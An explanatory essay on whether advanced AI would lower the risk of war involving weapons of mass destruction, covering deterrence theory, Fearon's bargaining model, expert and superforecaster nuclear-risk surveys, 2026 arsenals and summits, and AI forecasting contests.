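# Would advanced AI reduce the risk of war with weapons of mass destruction?

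## What are weapons of mass destruction, and how can they lead to war?

Weapons of mass destruction (WMD) are nuclear, biological, chemical and radiological weapons. Nine states have nuclear weapons, and a war between two of them could kill many millions of people. That danger exists whether or not artificial intelligence (AI) advances further. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does most cognitive work at least as well as skilled humans, might raise or lower the danger, and researchers disagree about which. Some see AGI as the solution, because it could give governments better information, more wealth and agreements that rivals can check. Others fear that the race to build it will cause a war. In a chapter of the collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon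 expects AGI to leave the nuclear powers about as able to destroy one another's cities as they are now.

Part of the disagreement concerns superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans in almost every field. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) write in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that it may follow soon after AGI. Fearon considers such definitions little more than placeholders, since nobody can describe in advance what such a mind could do, and he prefers to ask what it could not do.

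### The four kinds of weapon

A United Nations commission drew up the list of four in 1948. Its definition also covered any future weapon as destructive as the atomic bomb, as the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs recounts in *New weapons of mass destruction; radiological weapons* (1990).

Nuclear weapons kill mainly by blast and heat, and their radiation harms survivors for years. Chemical weapons poison people, and biological weapons infect them. Radiological weapons scatter radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, for instance by using an ordinary explosive. *A Middle East Zone Free from Non-conventional Weapons (4)*, from The Trench, places them between chemical and nuclear weapons because radiation is a kind of poisoning. Radiological weapons have played little part in war, and the United Nations knew of none in existence, according to its yearbook for 1985.

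The four types of weapon differ greatly in destructive power. Brookings (2016) reproduces a comparison by the Office of Technology Assessment, then a research agency of the US Congress, between a one-megaton hydrogen bomb, one aeroplane-load of sarin, a nerve gas, and one aeroplane-load of anthrax. The bomb flattens wooden and unreinforced brick houses across 190 square kilometres and kills between 570,000 and 1.9 million people. For sarin and anthrax, the comparison assumes that the attacker spreads them very efficiently over people with no protection. Real attacks with gas or germs would often be less effective.

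| Weapon | Lethality | Making it | Tracing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | One large bomb can kill more than a million people | Hard and expensive, because the explosive material is so difficult to produce | Easiest: the plants are conspicuous, and satellites see missile launches |
| Biological | Anthrax could match a small nuclear weapon, and a contagious germ could spread further | Much cheaper than a bomb, though spreading the agent well is difficult | Hardest: a small laboratory is enough, and an outbreak may look natural |
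| Chemical | One warhead could kill as many people as dozens or hundreds of conventional missiles | Easier than a bomb, but an attacker needs large amounts | Mixed: ordinary chemical plants can hide production, but residues identify the agent |
| Radiological | Usually few immediate deaths, with lasting contamination | Easiest, given a stolen medical or industrial source | Mixed: detectors find the radiation, but not who released it |

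These differences determine which remedies can work. The Office of Technology Assessment stressed that the weapons need distinct industries, and controls work best on steps that a state would struggle to complete without outside help. Making a nuclear bomb involves several such steps. Much of the equipment for growing germs is also used to make vaccines or beer, so export controls are less effective against biological weapons. How easily an attack can be traced also matters, because a threat to retaliate only deters attackers who expect the victim to identify them.

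### How the weapons enter a conflict

A state can use weapons of mass destruction against another state. The United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in 1945, and Iraq used chemical weapons against Iran in the 1980s. States have used biological weapons far less, and Fearon's chapter in Kreps and colleagues gives some likely reasons: fear of retaliation in kind, treaties, and the difficulty of keeping their own people from falling ill.

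A state can also threaten to use weapons of mass destruction to deter an attack or force a concession. The threat can shape a conflict even if nobody uses the weapons. During an unusually severe military crisis between India and Pakistan in May 2025, each country had to judge how far it could go before the other used its nuclear weapons.

Finally, a state can go to war to stop a rival from acquiring the weapons. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 for this reason. The United States gave Iraq's supposed arsenal as its main reason for invading in 2003, but the invaders found no such arsenal, so this kind of war can start over weapons that don't exist. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, SIPRI (2026), counts six armed conflicts between states in 2025, up from three in 2024. The six include the fighting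 between India and Pakistan and the fighting between Iran and Israel with the United States.

### Deterrence

Nuclear deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening nuclear retaliation. Before 1945, a state generally had to defeat an enemy's army before it could inflict the most harm on the people that army protected. A nuclear missile can destroy a city while the army defending it is still intact. Fearon, following the strategist Thomas Schelling, thinks this change was more revolutionary than the size of the explosions.

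The threat of retaliation works only if a state could still retaliate after a nuclear attack, an ability called second-strike capability. States build it by dividing their warheads among submarines, mobile launchers and bombers, so that an attacker would have to find and destroy all of them at nearly the same moment. When two rivals both have this capability against each other, the situation is known as mutual assured destruction.

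North Korea shows how much nuclear weapons can help protect a weak state. It has less than half of South Korea's population and 7 per cent of the United States', and its economy is tiny compared with theirs. A country in that position once needed a great-power ally to survive a determined invader. Fearon argues that North Korea no longer does, and that the thousands of extra American warheads make no difference as long as some North Korean ones would survive a first attack. American superiority has not persuaded the Kim regime to give up its nuclear programme either.

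A government that doubts whether its forces would survive an attack may adopt launch on warning, which means retaliating when sensors indicate an attack, before any warhead has landed. Missiles in fixed silos make this tempting because an attacker knows where they are. Leaders then have only minutes to decide whether the warning is real, and a false alarm could start a war. Launching that fast requires weapons that are ready to fire. SIPRI's *World nuclear forces* (2026) puts the world total at about 12,187 warheads, of which some 4,012 are with operational forces and 2,100 to 2,200 are on high alert on ballistic missiles. Nearly all of the warheads on high alert are Russian or American.

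### Why rational states fight

Even the winner of a war loses lives and money, so it is puzzling that wars happen. If two governments can foresee roughly how a war would go, they could agree on terms that reflect the likely outcome and avoid those losses. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, argues that a good explanation must therefore show what kept the two sides from a bargain both would have preferred, and not just that a state expected to gain by fighting.

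Suppose states A and B dispute a province worth 100 to each. A would win a war with probability 0.6, the winner would take the whole province, and each side would suffer losses worth 10. War is then worth 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50 to A and 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30 to B. A would rather settle than fight if it gets more than 50. B would rather settle if it keeps more than 30, which means A gets less than 70. So both sides would rather accept any split that gives A between 50 and 70 than fight.

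The width of that range, 20, is the sum of the two costs. In Fearon's notation, with the prize set at 1, the range runs from *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> to *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>, where *p* is A's chance of winning and the *c*'s are the costs of war. A peaceful bargain always exists under three mild assumptions: the states do not enjoy gambling, they can divide the prize, and they recognise that there is one true probability of victory, even if they disagree about what it is. Fearon found three ways in which rational states might still fail to reach such a bargain.

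One cause of war is private information combined with a reason to bluff. Suppose A believes it would win with probability 0.8, while B puts its own chances at 0.6. A now holds out for 70 and B refuses to let A have more than 50, so no deal satisfies both. Honest talk would bring the two estimates together, but each side gains by looking stronger or more determined than it is, and each knows this about the other. In July 1914 Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia, but Berlin already expected "some blustering in St. Petersburg". A side may also keep information secret because revealing it would give up a military advantage. Before Russia and Japan went to war in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could win, while the Japanese chief of staff thought the odds were even. Japan could hardly correct the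 Russians by explaining its war plan, since that would have helped them counter it.

Any state can threaten war, so a state that really would fight has to prove it by doing something a bluffer would not dare to do, such as mobilising troops. Such steps can be convincing because they raise the risk of war.

Fearon's second mechanism is the commitment problem, in which a deal fails because one side cannot credibly promise to keep it once its position improves. Both sides may know everything and still fight. Suppose the province yields 100 a year for ten years and war has a one-time cost of 10. A's chance of winning is 0.6 this year and will be 0.9 from next year on. If B fights now, it can expect 0.4 × 1,000 − 10 = 390. If it waits, A can dictate terms next year, when war would be worth only 0.1 × 900 − 10 = 80 to B. Even if A hands over the first year's entire yield, B ends up with about 180,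 so it does better by fighting now.

Under a fair deal, B would get 40 every year, or 400 in all, and A would get 600, so both would do better than they could expect to do in a war. But nobody can hold A to the deal once A is strong, so B starts a preventive war while it still can. In Fearon's version, B may attack even if it has no fear that A will ever invade, because the peace A will be able to impose is bad enough to make war the better choice.

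The third possibility is a prize that the two sides cannot divide, such as a throne. Fearon thought this logically sound but seldom important, because states can usually pay each other off or trade one issue against another, and could even draw lots. Powell (2006) argued that indivisible stakes are really commitment problems. Two states could avoid war by holding a lottery weighted by each side's chance of winning it, but only if the loser could be trusted to accept the result.

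Fearon's theory doesn't fully explain why wars happen, because states can always keep secrets or break promises, yet most of the time there is no war. Gartzke (1999), in *War Is in the Error Term*, concludes that Fearon's conditions are necessary but not sufficient for war, and that explaining why a particular war broke out is almost like explaining why a coin landed heads. Fearon conceded part of this. He also set aside irrational leaders and leaders who gain from a war while others die in it, though he thought both were important in practice. His model is most useful for narrowing down the possible causes of a war.

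### When war costs more than the prize

Nuclear retaliation would raise each side's losses from war, say from 10 to 200. War is then worth 60 − 200 = −140 to A and 40 − 200 = −160 to B, so each side would do better under any split of the province, even one that gave it nothing. Overconfidence about winning no longer matters much, since even a state certain of victory would end up at −100. If both sides can retaliate and both understand these numbers, neither should choose nuclear war over any settlement of the dispute. The most likely causes of such a war are error, brinkmanship, fear of future weakness, and belief in a safe first strike.

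Error is the simplest of these, because it can lead to war without any quarrel over the province. A leader who wrongly believes that missiles are already on their way thinks it is too late to choose peace.

Brinkmanship is harder to dismiss as a mistake. A state's threat to start a war that it values at −140 is not very believable, but a threat to let a crisis continue, with some chance that it leads to war, can be. Suppose A holds 60 of the province and B demands another 20. Giving in would leave A with 40. Standing firm would leave it with 60 if B backs down and −140 if war follows, so standing firm is better as long as the chance of war is below 10 per cent. The same calculation for B, which would gain 20 if A gave in and get −160 from war, gives a limit of about 9 per cent. Each can therefore reasonably run a risk of several per cent if it expects the other to yield, but they cannot both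 be right that the other will yield. Ten such crises, each with a 5 per cent chance of war, would add up to a 40 per cent chance. In a chapter in Kreps and colleagues, Fearon compares wars before the nuclear age to wrestling matches, which the stronger side tends to win, and nuclear crises to auctions in which states bid with risk, where a weaker state that cares more can outbid a stronger one.

Fear of future weakness is less likely to lead to an attack when retaliation is certain. If the harm war did to B in the ten-year example rose from 10 to 2,000, B would get −1,600 by attacking and at worst nothing by waiting, so it would wait. This helps to explain why preventive attacks have targeted Iraq and Iran, which had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. A nuclear power might still attack if it expected to lose its deterrent, perhaps because a rival was about to build AGI. It would then risk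 losing its independence as well as a province, and almost any harm from war can seem small compared with that.

A state that believes it can destroy the enemy's arsenal in a single strike no longer expects heavy losses from war. Suppose that whichever state strikes first wins with probability 0.9 and loses only 10 in the fighting. Each then expects 80 from attacking, and no division of the 100 at stake gives both states 80. Fearon's 1995 article compares such states to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace, but neither of whom can safely turn his back. He doubted that this pure case had ever occurred. Even the leaders of 1914, who greatly overrated the advantage of attacking first, had lived at peace with the same weapons for years. He thought it more plausible that first-strike advantages narrow the range of workable bargains and so make every other cause of war more dangerous.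 His later chapter applies this argument to nuclear weapons. He considers a planned attack out of the blue unlikely and sees a greater risk in a crisis where each side fears that the other is about to strike. Rendall and colleagues point out that this fear could make states quick to attack even if neither could really disarm the other.

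## How likely is such a war if AI changes nothing?

Nuclear weapons have been used in only one war, so nobody can calculate the chance of another from past cases. Most estimates come instead from experts and from "superforecasters", people with a good record at forecasting. In the largest survey of this kind, the typical expert gave a 5 per cent chance that nuclear weapons will kill more than 10 million people by 2045, and the typical superforecaster gave 1 per cent. These are roughly 1 in 400 and 1 in 2,000 a year. Forecasters already allow for AI, so neither figure is an estimate for a world in which AI changes nothing.

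### The 2024 survey

*Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports the survey, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran with Open Nuclear Network, an organisation that works to reduce nuclear risk. The participants were 110 experts on nuclear policy and 41 superforecasters, people who had outperformed experts and intelligence analysts in forecasting tournaments or had since shown equal skill. In spring 2024 they answered questions about how a catastrophe might come about, and in the summer they rated policies that might prevent one. The median participant spent nine hours on both rounds combined.

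A catastrophe here meant more than 10 million deaths from nuclear weapons within five years. A single bomb on a battlefield would not count, so the chance of any nuclear use must be higher than these figures.

| Group | Median chance by 2045 | Middle half of answers | Median as a yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110 experts | 5% | 1% to 18.5% | 0.24% |
| 41 superforecasters | 1% | 0.15% to 2.3% | 0.05% |
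| 401 members of the US public | 10% | 1% to 35% | 0.50% |

The last column assumes that every year is equally dangerous. If the chance over *n* years is *P*, the yearly rate *r* satisfies (1 − *r*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 1 − *P*. The experts' forecast covers 21 years, so *r* = 1 − 0.95<sup>1/21</sup>, or about 0.0024. But most of the risk probably falls in a few crises. *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025), a pilot study from the Carnegie Endowment, describes one in autumn 2022. According to the journalist Bob Woodward, US intelligence saw a 50 per cent chance that Russia would use tactical nuclear weapons if Ukraine encircled its troops in Kherson.

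The experts in the 2024 survey thought a war between Russia and NATO was the most likely source of a catastrophe, but they spread the risk fairly evenly across that conflict and four others: China and the United States, the Korean Peninsula, India and Pakistan, and Israel and Iran. The median expert thought that fighting between Russia and the United States with more than 500 deaths in a year would triple the risk, but put the chance of such fighting before 2030 at only 5 per cent. For a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, the median estimates were a 25 per cent chance and a 2.3-fold increase in the risk. These multipliers include more than the effect of the event itself, since an invasion of Taiwan would also be a sign that relations had already collapsed.

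The median expert put the chance of fighting on that scale between India and Pakistan at 20 per cent, and thought such fighting would raise the risk of catastrophe by 40 per cent. The two countries fought in May 2025, about a year after the first survey. India struck Pakistani air and missile bases that probably have nuclear roles, according to SIPRI findings reported in Russia Herald's *With approx 190 warheads, India widens nuke arsenal lead over Pakistan* (2026), and both governments took steps to avoid escalation. This could be evidence that deterrence worked, or that nuclear weapons no longer keep such rivals from attacking each other's bases.

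Experts and superforecasters disagreed most about the risk of an inadvertent nuclear attack, in which a government strikes because it wrongly believes it is under attack. In 1983, for example, a false alarm indicated an attack on the Soviet Union. The experts' median probability of an inadvertent attack before 2030 was 1.3 per cent, while the superforecasters' was 0.1 per cent. Both groups thought a deliberate attack in that period unlikely, with medians of 1 per cent and 0.5 per cent. Much of the dispute over nuclear risk is therefore about how reliable people and warning systems are.

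Williams and colleagues also asked how much six policies would reduce the risk and how likely governments were to adopt them within a few years.

| Policy | Cut in risk (experts) | Cut in risk (superforecasters) | Chance of adoption (experts) | Chance of adoption (superforecasters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure crisis network linking the leaders of all nuclear states | 25% | 15% | 15% | 10% |
| Reviews by each nuclear state of how its weapons could be launched in error | 20% | 10% | 15% | 7% |
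| Joint assessment of AI in nuclear command, with a moratorium on high-risk uses | 20% | 7% | 20% | 9% |
| Ratification of the nuclear test ban by all nuclear states | 10% | 5% | 6.5% | 5% |
| End of the US president's sole authority to order a launch | 10% | 3% | 10% | 4% |
| Treaty against making more bomb material | 9% | 3% | 5% | 5% |
| All six together | 50% | 42% | not asked | not asked |

Both groups ranked the crisis network first. Its supporters often cited the Cuban missile crisis, while doubters pointed out that some governments have not used the hotlines they already have. If the experts are right, the world could halve its nuclear risk with measures people have already devised without AI, but governments will probably not take them.

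### Why the estimates differ so much

The world has gone 81 years without a nuclear catastrophe. This record makes very high estimates of the yearly risk implausible, but it barely helps to distinguish 0.05 per cent from 1 per cent. If the risk had been constant since 1945, the chance of avoiding a catastrophe for all those years would have been 96 per cent at the superforecasters' rate, 82 per cent at the experts' rate and 44 per cent at 1 per cent a year. The chance falls below one in twenty only if the yearly risk is above about 3.6 per cent.

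Older surveys, which Williams and colleagues collected, fall across much of that range. They also asked about different events:

| Survey | Event | Median forecast | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997, 11 nuclear experts | Nuclear weapons used in combat by 2047 | 29% | 0.68% |
| 2005, 79 security experts | Nuclear attack within ten years | 20% | 2.2% |
| 2015, 50 security experts | Nuclear war deadlier than the Second World War within 25 years | 5% | 0.2% |
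| 2022, 12 experts | Nuclear weapons cut the human population by a tenth by 2050 | 3.4% | 0.12% |
| 2022, 88 superforecasters | The same | 1.8% | 0.06% |

No nuclear attack occurred in the ten years after the 2005 survey. This is some evidence that the experts were too pessimistic, but it doesn't refute their forecast, because they put the chance of no attack at 80 per cent.

The 2022 superforecasters gave the loss of a tenth of humanity, some 800 million deaths, about the same yearly chance as the 2024 superforecasters gave 10 million deaths. The 2024 figure should be clearly higher, because any war that killed 800 million people that quickly would also count as one that killed 10 million, and many smaller wars would count too. Differences between the questions therefore cannot fully explain the forecasts. The two groups were not identical, and opinions can change in two years, but the mismatch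 is a reason to trust these numbers only to within a factor of several.

The Carnegie study instead started with a crisis and estimated how likely it was to escalate. In three workshops, 36 experts and skilled forecasters received short scenarios set in 2029. In each, 25 people had just died in a clash between the United States and North Korea, Russia or China, or in a crisis likely to draw them in. Participants then estimated the chance that the crisis would escalate from each threshold to the next. The thresholds started at 100 further deaths and rose through a nuclear alert and the first nuclear explosion to an attack on an American state. Participants could also allow for a crisis skipping thresholds.

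The organisers found an "extraordinary level of uncertainty". Participants disagreed about the likely route to nuclear use, about whether the way a crisis began would affect how it escalated, and to a lesser extent about whether anyone could control a war after the first nuclear strike. Disagreements about individual steps compound when their probabilities are multiplied. If five steps each have a 50 per cent chance, a crisis passes through all five about 3 per cent of the time. Lowering each chance to 20 per cent cuts that to 0.03 per cent. In a March 2022 exercise cited in the study, eight forecasters with excellent records estimated the risk of dying from a Russian nuclear weapon over London in the following month, and their highest estimate was four million times their lowest.

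It is unclear whether the superforecasters or the experts deserve more trust. Superforecasters have the better record, but most of the evidence for such skill comes from questions that resolve within six months. Williams and colleagues tried an indirect test by asking participants to predict the median expert's answers. The third of experts who were worst at predicting the group's answers about catastrophe gave a median risk of 25 per cent, while the best third gave 2 per cent. But experts who were better at predicting the group's answers about events before 2030 tended to give higher risks, so the test doesn't settle whose forecasts to trust. The sample also contained few people from Russia, China or the Koreas, whose governments would make many of the decisions about war.

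The forecasts also include whatever good or harm each forecaster expected from AI by 2045, because the main survey question set no condition on it. The median expert thought that controls on AI in nuclear command would cut the risk by a fifth, which makes sense only if AI there adds to the danger. Taking out that fifth lowers the experts' yearly rate from 0.24 to about 0.19 per cent. This still isn't a forecast without AI, because AI could affect the risk in many other ways, including some that reduce it. Anyone who uses 0.24 per cent as the background risk when arguing for building AGI sooner may therefore be counting some of AI's own dangers as a reason to build it sooner.

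### Arsenals and treaties in 2026

The forecasters gave their answers before the fighting of 2025, the attacks on Iran and the end of the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces. The number of nuclear warheads with operational forces also rose by 100 in the year to January 2026, even though the world total fell by 54, according to The Korea Herald's *Deployed nuclear warheads rise as NK expands arsenal*. The total is falling only because Russia and the United States are still dismantling retired warheads. SIPRI expects the long decline to reverse in the coming years, as dismantling slows and deployment speeds up (*Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks*, 2026).

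Russia has about 5,420 warheads and the United States about 5,042. LB.ua's *РФ і Китай нарощують ядерні арсенали* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the SIPRI figures, puts Russia's deployed warheads at 1,796, the most since 2017. SIPRI also counted 12 Indian warheads as deployed, the first time it has counted any. North Korea's arsenal grew from about 50 warheads to 60, and the country has enough material for at least 30 more.

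China attracts the most attention because its arsenal has grown so fast. It had about 620 warheads in January 2026, up from 600 a year before, and had deployed 34 of them, up from 24. In 2023 the US Defense Department expected China to have more than 1,000 operational warheads by 2030, according to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*. To reach 1,000 in four years, China would have to add about 95 a year, nearly five times the 20 that SIPRI estimates it added in 2025. One slow year is weak evidence that growth will stay slow, especially when outsiders have to estimate the numbers.

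A larger Chinese nuclear force could make war more or less likely. It would be harder to destroy in a first strike, which could make China's leaders less nervous in a crisis. But warheads mounted on missiles in peacetime can be launched hastily, and a bigger arsenal would make any war deadlier.

New START, the treaty that expired in February 2026, had capped deployed strategic warheads at 1,550 on each side. Russia had already stopped taking part in inspections and data exchanges in 2023, so the treaty's end removed limits that each side was finding harder to check. Williams and colleagues had asked 25 experts about a successor treaty. The median expert gave it a 20 per cent chance and thought it would cut the risk of catastrophe by 20 per cent. On those numbers, ruling out a successor would raise a 5 per cent forecast only to about 5.25 per cent, because the forecast already treated a successor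 as unlikely.

### What the Shenzhen meeting agreed

Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in the Chinese city of Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, the first joint meeting of the leaders of the three largest nuclear powers. In their declaration, published in full by Global Times as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), they reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. The declaration's other three points concern reform of the United Nations, supplies of refined petroleum, and the immunity of state officials from international courts.

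They set no date or format for this dialogue and accepted no limits on their arsenals. Putin conceded afterwards that nobody would be forced to carry out the decisions. China still wants the United States and Russia to make large cuts before it accepts limits of its own. Xi made the most practical proposal, for regular high-level exchanges and a crisis-communication mechanism among the three powers, according to Kang in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit With Nuclear Arms Control*. The declaration does not include this proposal, which resembles the policy that forecasters rated most effective in 2024, though with three members instead of nine.

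The sentence about nuclear war comes from a 1985 statement by Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev. Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge* credits that statement with helping to prepare the ground for the arms treaties of 1987 and 1991. However, the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France issued the same sentence in January 2022, and Russia invaded Ukraine the next month. The sentence seems to help when governments already want to negotiate, but there is little sign that it makes them want to.

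Putin said the three leaders discussed the threats that AI's development could bring, according to Darik News' *Путин*, which draws on Reuters. Gulf News' *'No winners in nuclear war'* reports a pledge of closer cooperation on AI, but the published declaration does not mention AI.

Trump and Xi made a more specific commitment in their separate meeting that day, according to the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. He said afterwards that they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (Reuters, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, in The Straits Times). The Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) is vaguer, saying only that Xi called for the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control. If Bessent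 is right, the agreement goes further than the one Xi reached with Joe Biden in November 2024, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons. Neither account explains how one government could check what the other does.

The United States and China had made more progress on communication in September. At a summit in Washington, they agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Trump also said at the summit that the United States would not slow its development of AI.

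### Wars over weapons programmes

Governments have gone to war over nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes for reasons unrelated to AI. When the United States and its allies invaded Iraq in March 2003, President George W. Bush said the aims were to disarm Iraq, free its people and defend the world from grave danger. American investigators later concluded that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stockpile in 1991. Saddam Hussein could have done more to prove this, but after his capture he told his American interrogator that he had feared looking weak to Iran. This is close to Fearon's first cause of war, private information combined with a reason to bluff.

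Iran did have a large nuclear programme, and the dispute was about where it was leading. Iran had enriched uranium to 60 per cent, far beyond what power stations need and close to weapons grade. In March 2025 the US director of national intelligence told Congress that Iran was not building a bomb. Israel still attacked in June. Its prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said the aim was to roll back a threat to Israel's survival, and the targets included missile sites as well as nuclear ones. The United States then bombed three nuclear sites, and Trump said the objective was to destroy Iran's capacity to enrich uranium. Even a perfect report on Iran's current activities might not have prevented these attacks, because Israel feared what Iran could do later.

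The United States and Israel went to war with Iran again on 28 February 2026. In Shenzhen that November, Trump said that American operations against Iran had served to prevent proliferation, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *China, US and Russia agree to boost oil product output, supplies*. Governments have an interest in describing their wars this way, so his statement is better evidence of how he justified the war than of all the reasons for it.

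Such attacks may delay a weapons programme, but they can also persuade other governments that only a finished bomb will protect them. SIPRI's director, Karim Haggag, warns that influential people, including some world leaders, are already recommending nuclear weapons as a guarantee against attack. In the 2024 survey, the median expert gave Iran a 25 per cent chance of getting nuclear weapons by 2030 and thought Iran having them would raise the risk of catastrophe by half.

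Chemical weapons have killed people in several recent conflicts, but far too few to count in forecasts of 10 million deaths. Sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus, in August 2013. Syria then joined the treaty banning chemical weapons and handed over its declared stockpile, but investigators from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) found that its air force later used sarin and chlorine. Islamic State used mustard gas in Syria and Iraq without a state's industry behind it. In May 2024 the United States accused Russia of using chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War, against Ukrainian troops. Russia denies using chemical weapons. Later that year the OPCW confirmed that samples from a Ukrainian trench contained CS, a riot-control gas that the treaty bans as a weapon of war.

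## Could better prediction and greater wealth remove reasons for war?

The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 over weapons that no longer existed, so better information might have prevented that war. Some researchers hope that AGI would give governments such information about one another and make countries so rich that they had less to fight over. Both hopes fit part of the theory of why states fight. But AI has predicted well on public, short-term questions, and whether states go to war often depends on what a rival is hiding. Greater wealth would also do little to settle disputes over territory or power.

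### Kreps's case for a fast arrival

The political scientist Sarah Kreps argues in her chapter of a joint work (Kreps and colleagues) that AGI could make crises between great powers less dangerous. She starts from the security dilemma, which she takes from Robert Jervis, in which a state that arms to protect itself can make others feel less safe. A country may see its missile shield as defensive while a rival sees it as cover for an attack. If the rival cannot tell which it is, it assumes the worst and arms as well. Each side may come to think it safer to strike now than to face a stronger enemy later. Kreps sees this uncertainty as a cause of the crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba between 1945 and 1962.

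AI makes rivals harder to judge. Governments can count missiles, but progress in AI depends on data, private code and computing centres that outsiders struggle to assess. Companies do much of the leading work for their own reasons, so a commercial decision could set off a crisis that no government intended. Kreps thinks the years before AGI are the most dangerous because states cannot tell how close their rivals are or what they plan to do.

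Kreps imagines AGI being used to simulate crises rather than to choose targets. Before imposing a blockade, for instance, a government might use AGI to predict the effects on politics at home and how a rival would interpret the move. Governments and companies would build their own simulators, but they could agree on common tests, starting assumptions and formats for the results. Kreps thinks the sameness that critics dislike in AI writing and art would be useful here, because two governments that expect the same consequences from a move are less likely to misread each other. She concludes that a fast, visible arrival of AGI would be safer than a long, unclear one.

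Fearon's bargaining model gives this idea some support. In the example of a province worth 100, where war costs each side 10, a deal is possible if A's estimate of its chance of winning is no more than 20 percentage points above B's estimate of that chance. A shared simulation that narrowed the gap from 40 points to 15 would make a deal possible, even if both estimates were still wrong.

Shared errors about escalation would do more harm. If both governments' simulators wrongly predicted that a limited strike would go unanswered, their agreement would make the strike more likely. Kreps accepts that shared systems could spread flawed assumptions, especially if leaders took the results as neutral truth.

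Better forecasts could also make the commitment problem worse. In the example of the province that yields 100 a year for ten years, B can expect 390 from attacking now. Suppose B sees only a 20 per cent chance that A will grow stronger next year. A war next year would be worth 350 to B if A does not grow stronger and 80 if it does. A can prevent an attack now by handing over the whole first year's yield, because waiting is then worth at least 100 + 0.8 × 350 + 0.2 × 80 = 396 to B. Now suppose B learns from a reliable forecast that A will certainly grow stronger. Even with the whole first year's yield, waiting is worth only 100 + 80 = 180 to B, so B attacks. A government that could foresee exactly when its rival would overtake it might therefore start a preventive war that it would not have started if it had been uncertain.

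### Kreps's assumptions in late 2026

Kreps put full AGI 15 to 30 years away, or between 2040 and 2055 counting from 2025. She also assumed moderate transparency, meaning that governments and leading companies could follow one another's progress through published tests, signs of how much computing power each was using and disclosures about new models, even if the details stayed secret.

Her timetable now looks too slow. Miles Brundage, who also contributed to Kreps and colleagues, predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. Rendall and colleagues report that many people expect AGI within a decade and that a few think it has already arrived. Even good forecasters keep underestimating AI. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), from the blog Astral Codex Ten, recounts that in the summer of 2026 they gave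 AI a 5 per cent chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem, one of a famous set of questions in mathematics, before the end of the year, but AI had solved one by November.

If AGI is only a few years away, the murky period will be shorter than Kreps feared, which is good by her reasoning. But governments will also have less time to agree on the tests and formats that shared simulations would need.

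The assumption about transparency is more doubtful. Rendall and colleagues note that nobody can count AI the way they count planes or missiles, and that measurements of its abilities are imprecise and often wrong. Kreps herself describes a prisoner's dilemma, in which a state that reveals its progress may lose out to one that doesn't. AGI's arrival might not resolve this uncertainty, because people disagree about what would count as AGI. If superintelligence soon followed, governments might know least about one another's abilities just after AGI appeared. A fast but secret arrival would not meet Kreps's conditions, and Brundage thinks speed is dangerous in itself because competitors cut corners on safety.

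### What the forecasting contests measured

AI became much better at predicting world events in 2026. On 5 September an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest, for the first time. Other AI systems came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). The questions included the price of Brent crude oil and whether a hantavirus outbreak would spread beyond a ship's passengers. Entrants scored more points for forecasts that were closer to the truth and stayed close for longer. Jeffrey Liang, who developed the winning system, spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it.

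The people who enter the Cup are not necessarily the best human forecasters. FutureEval, another Metaculus contest, is a stricter test because it compares a team of the ten best bots with a team of ten professional forecasters. On a yes-or-no question, the bots' score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the probability they gave the actual outcome divided by the probability the professionals gave it. In the second quarter of 2025 the bots averaged −20, which means they typically gave the actual outcome about 18 per cent less probability than the professionals did. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson 2026) reports that they averaged −0.26 that summer, or about a quarter of 1 per cent less. If the teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large more than nine times in ten.

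The four best individual forecasters were still people, though, and adding more bots did not help. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. So if governments built many simulators and averaged the results, as they might under a loose version of Kreps's plan, they could get worse forecasts than a few good simulators would give them.

ForecastBench, another test, shows a similar trend, as the Forecasting Research Institute reported in July 2026 in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The company Good Judgment, which sells human forecasts and so has a stake in the matter, objected in *Not So Fast* that the institute was comparing new AI with forecasts people had made in 2024, mostly working alone. That objection doesn't apply to FutureEval, whose professionals answer the same new questions as the bots and can discuss them. Good Judgment's complaint about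 the questions is harder to answer, because many of them concern things like interest rates or temperatures, which have long records, while decision-makers often need forecasts about new situations with little data.

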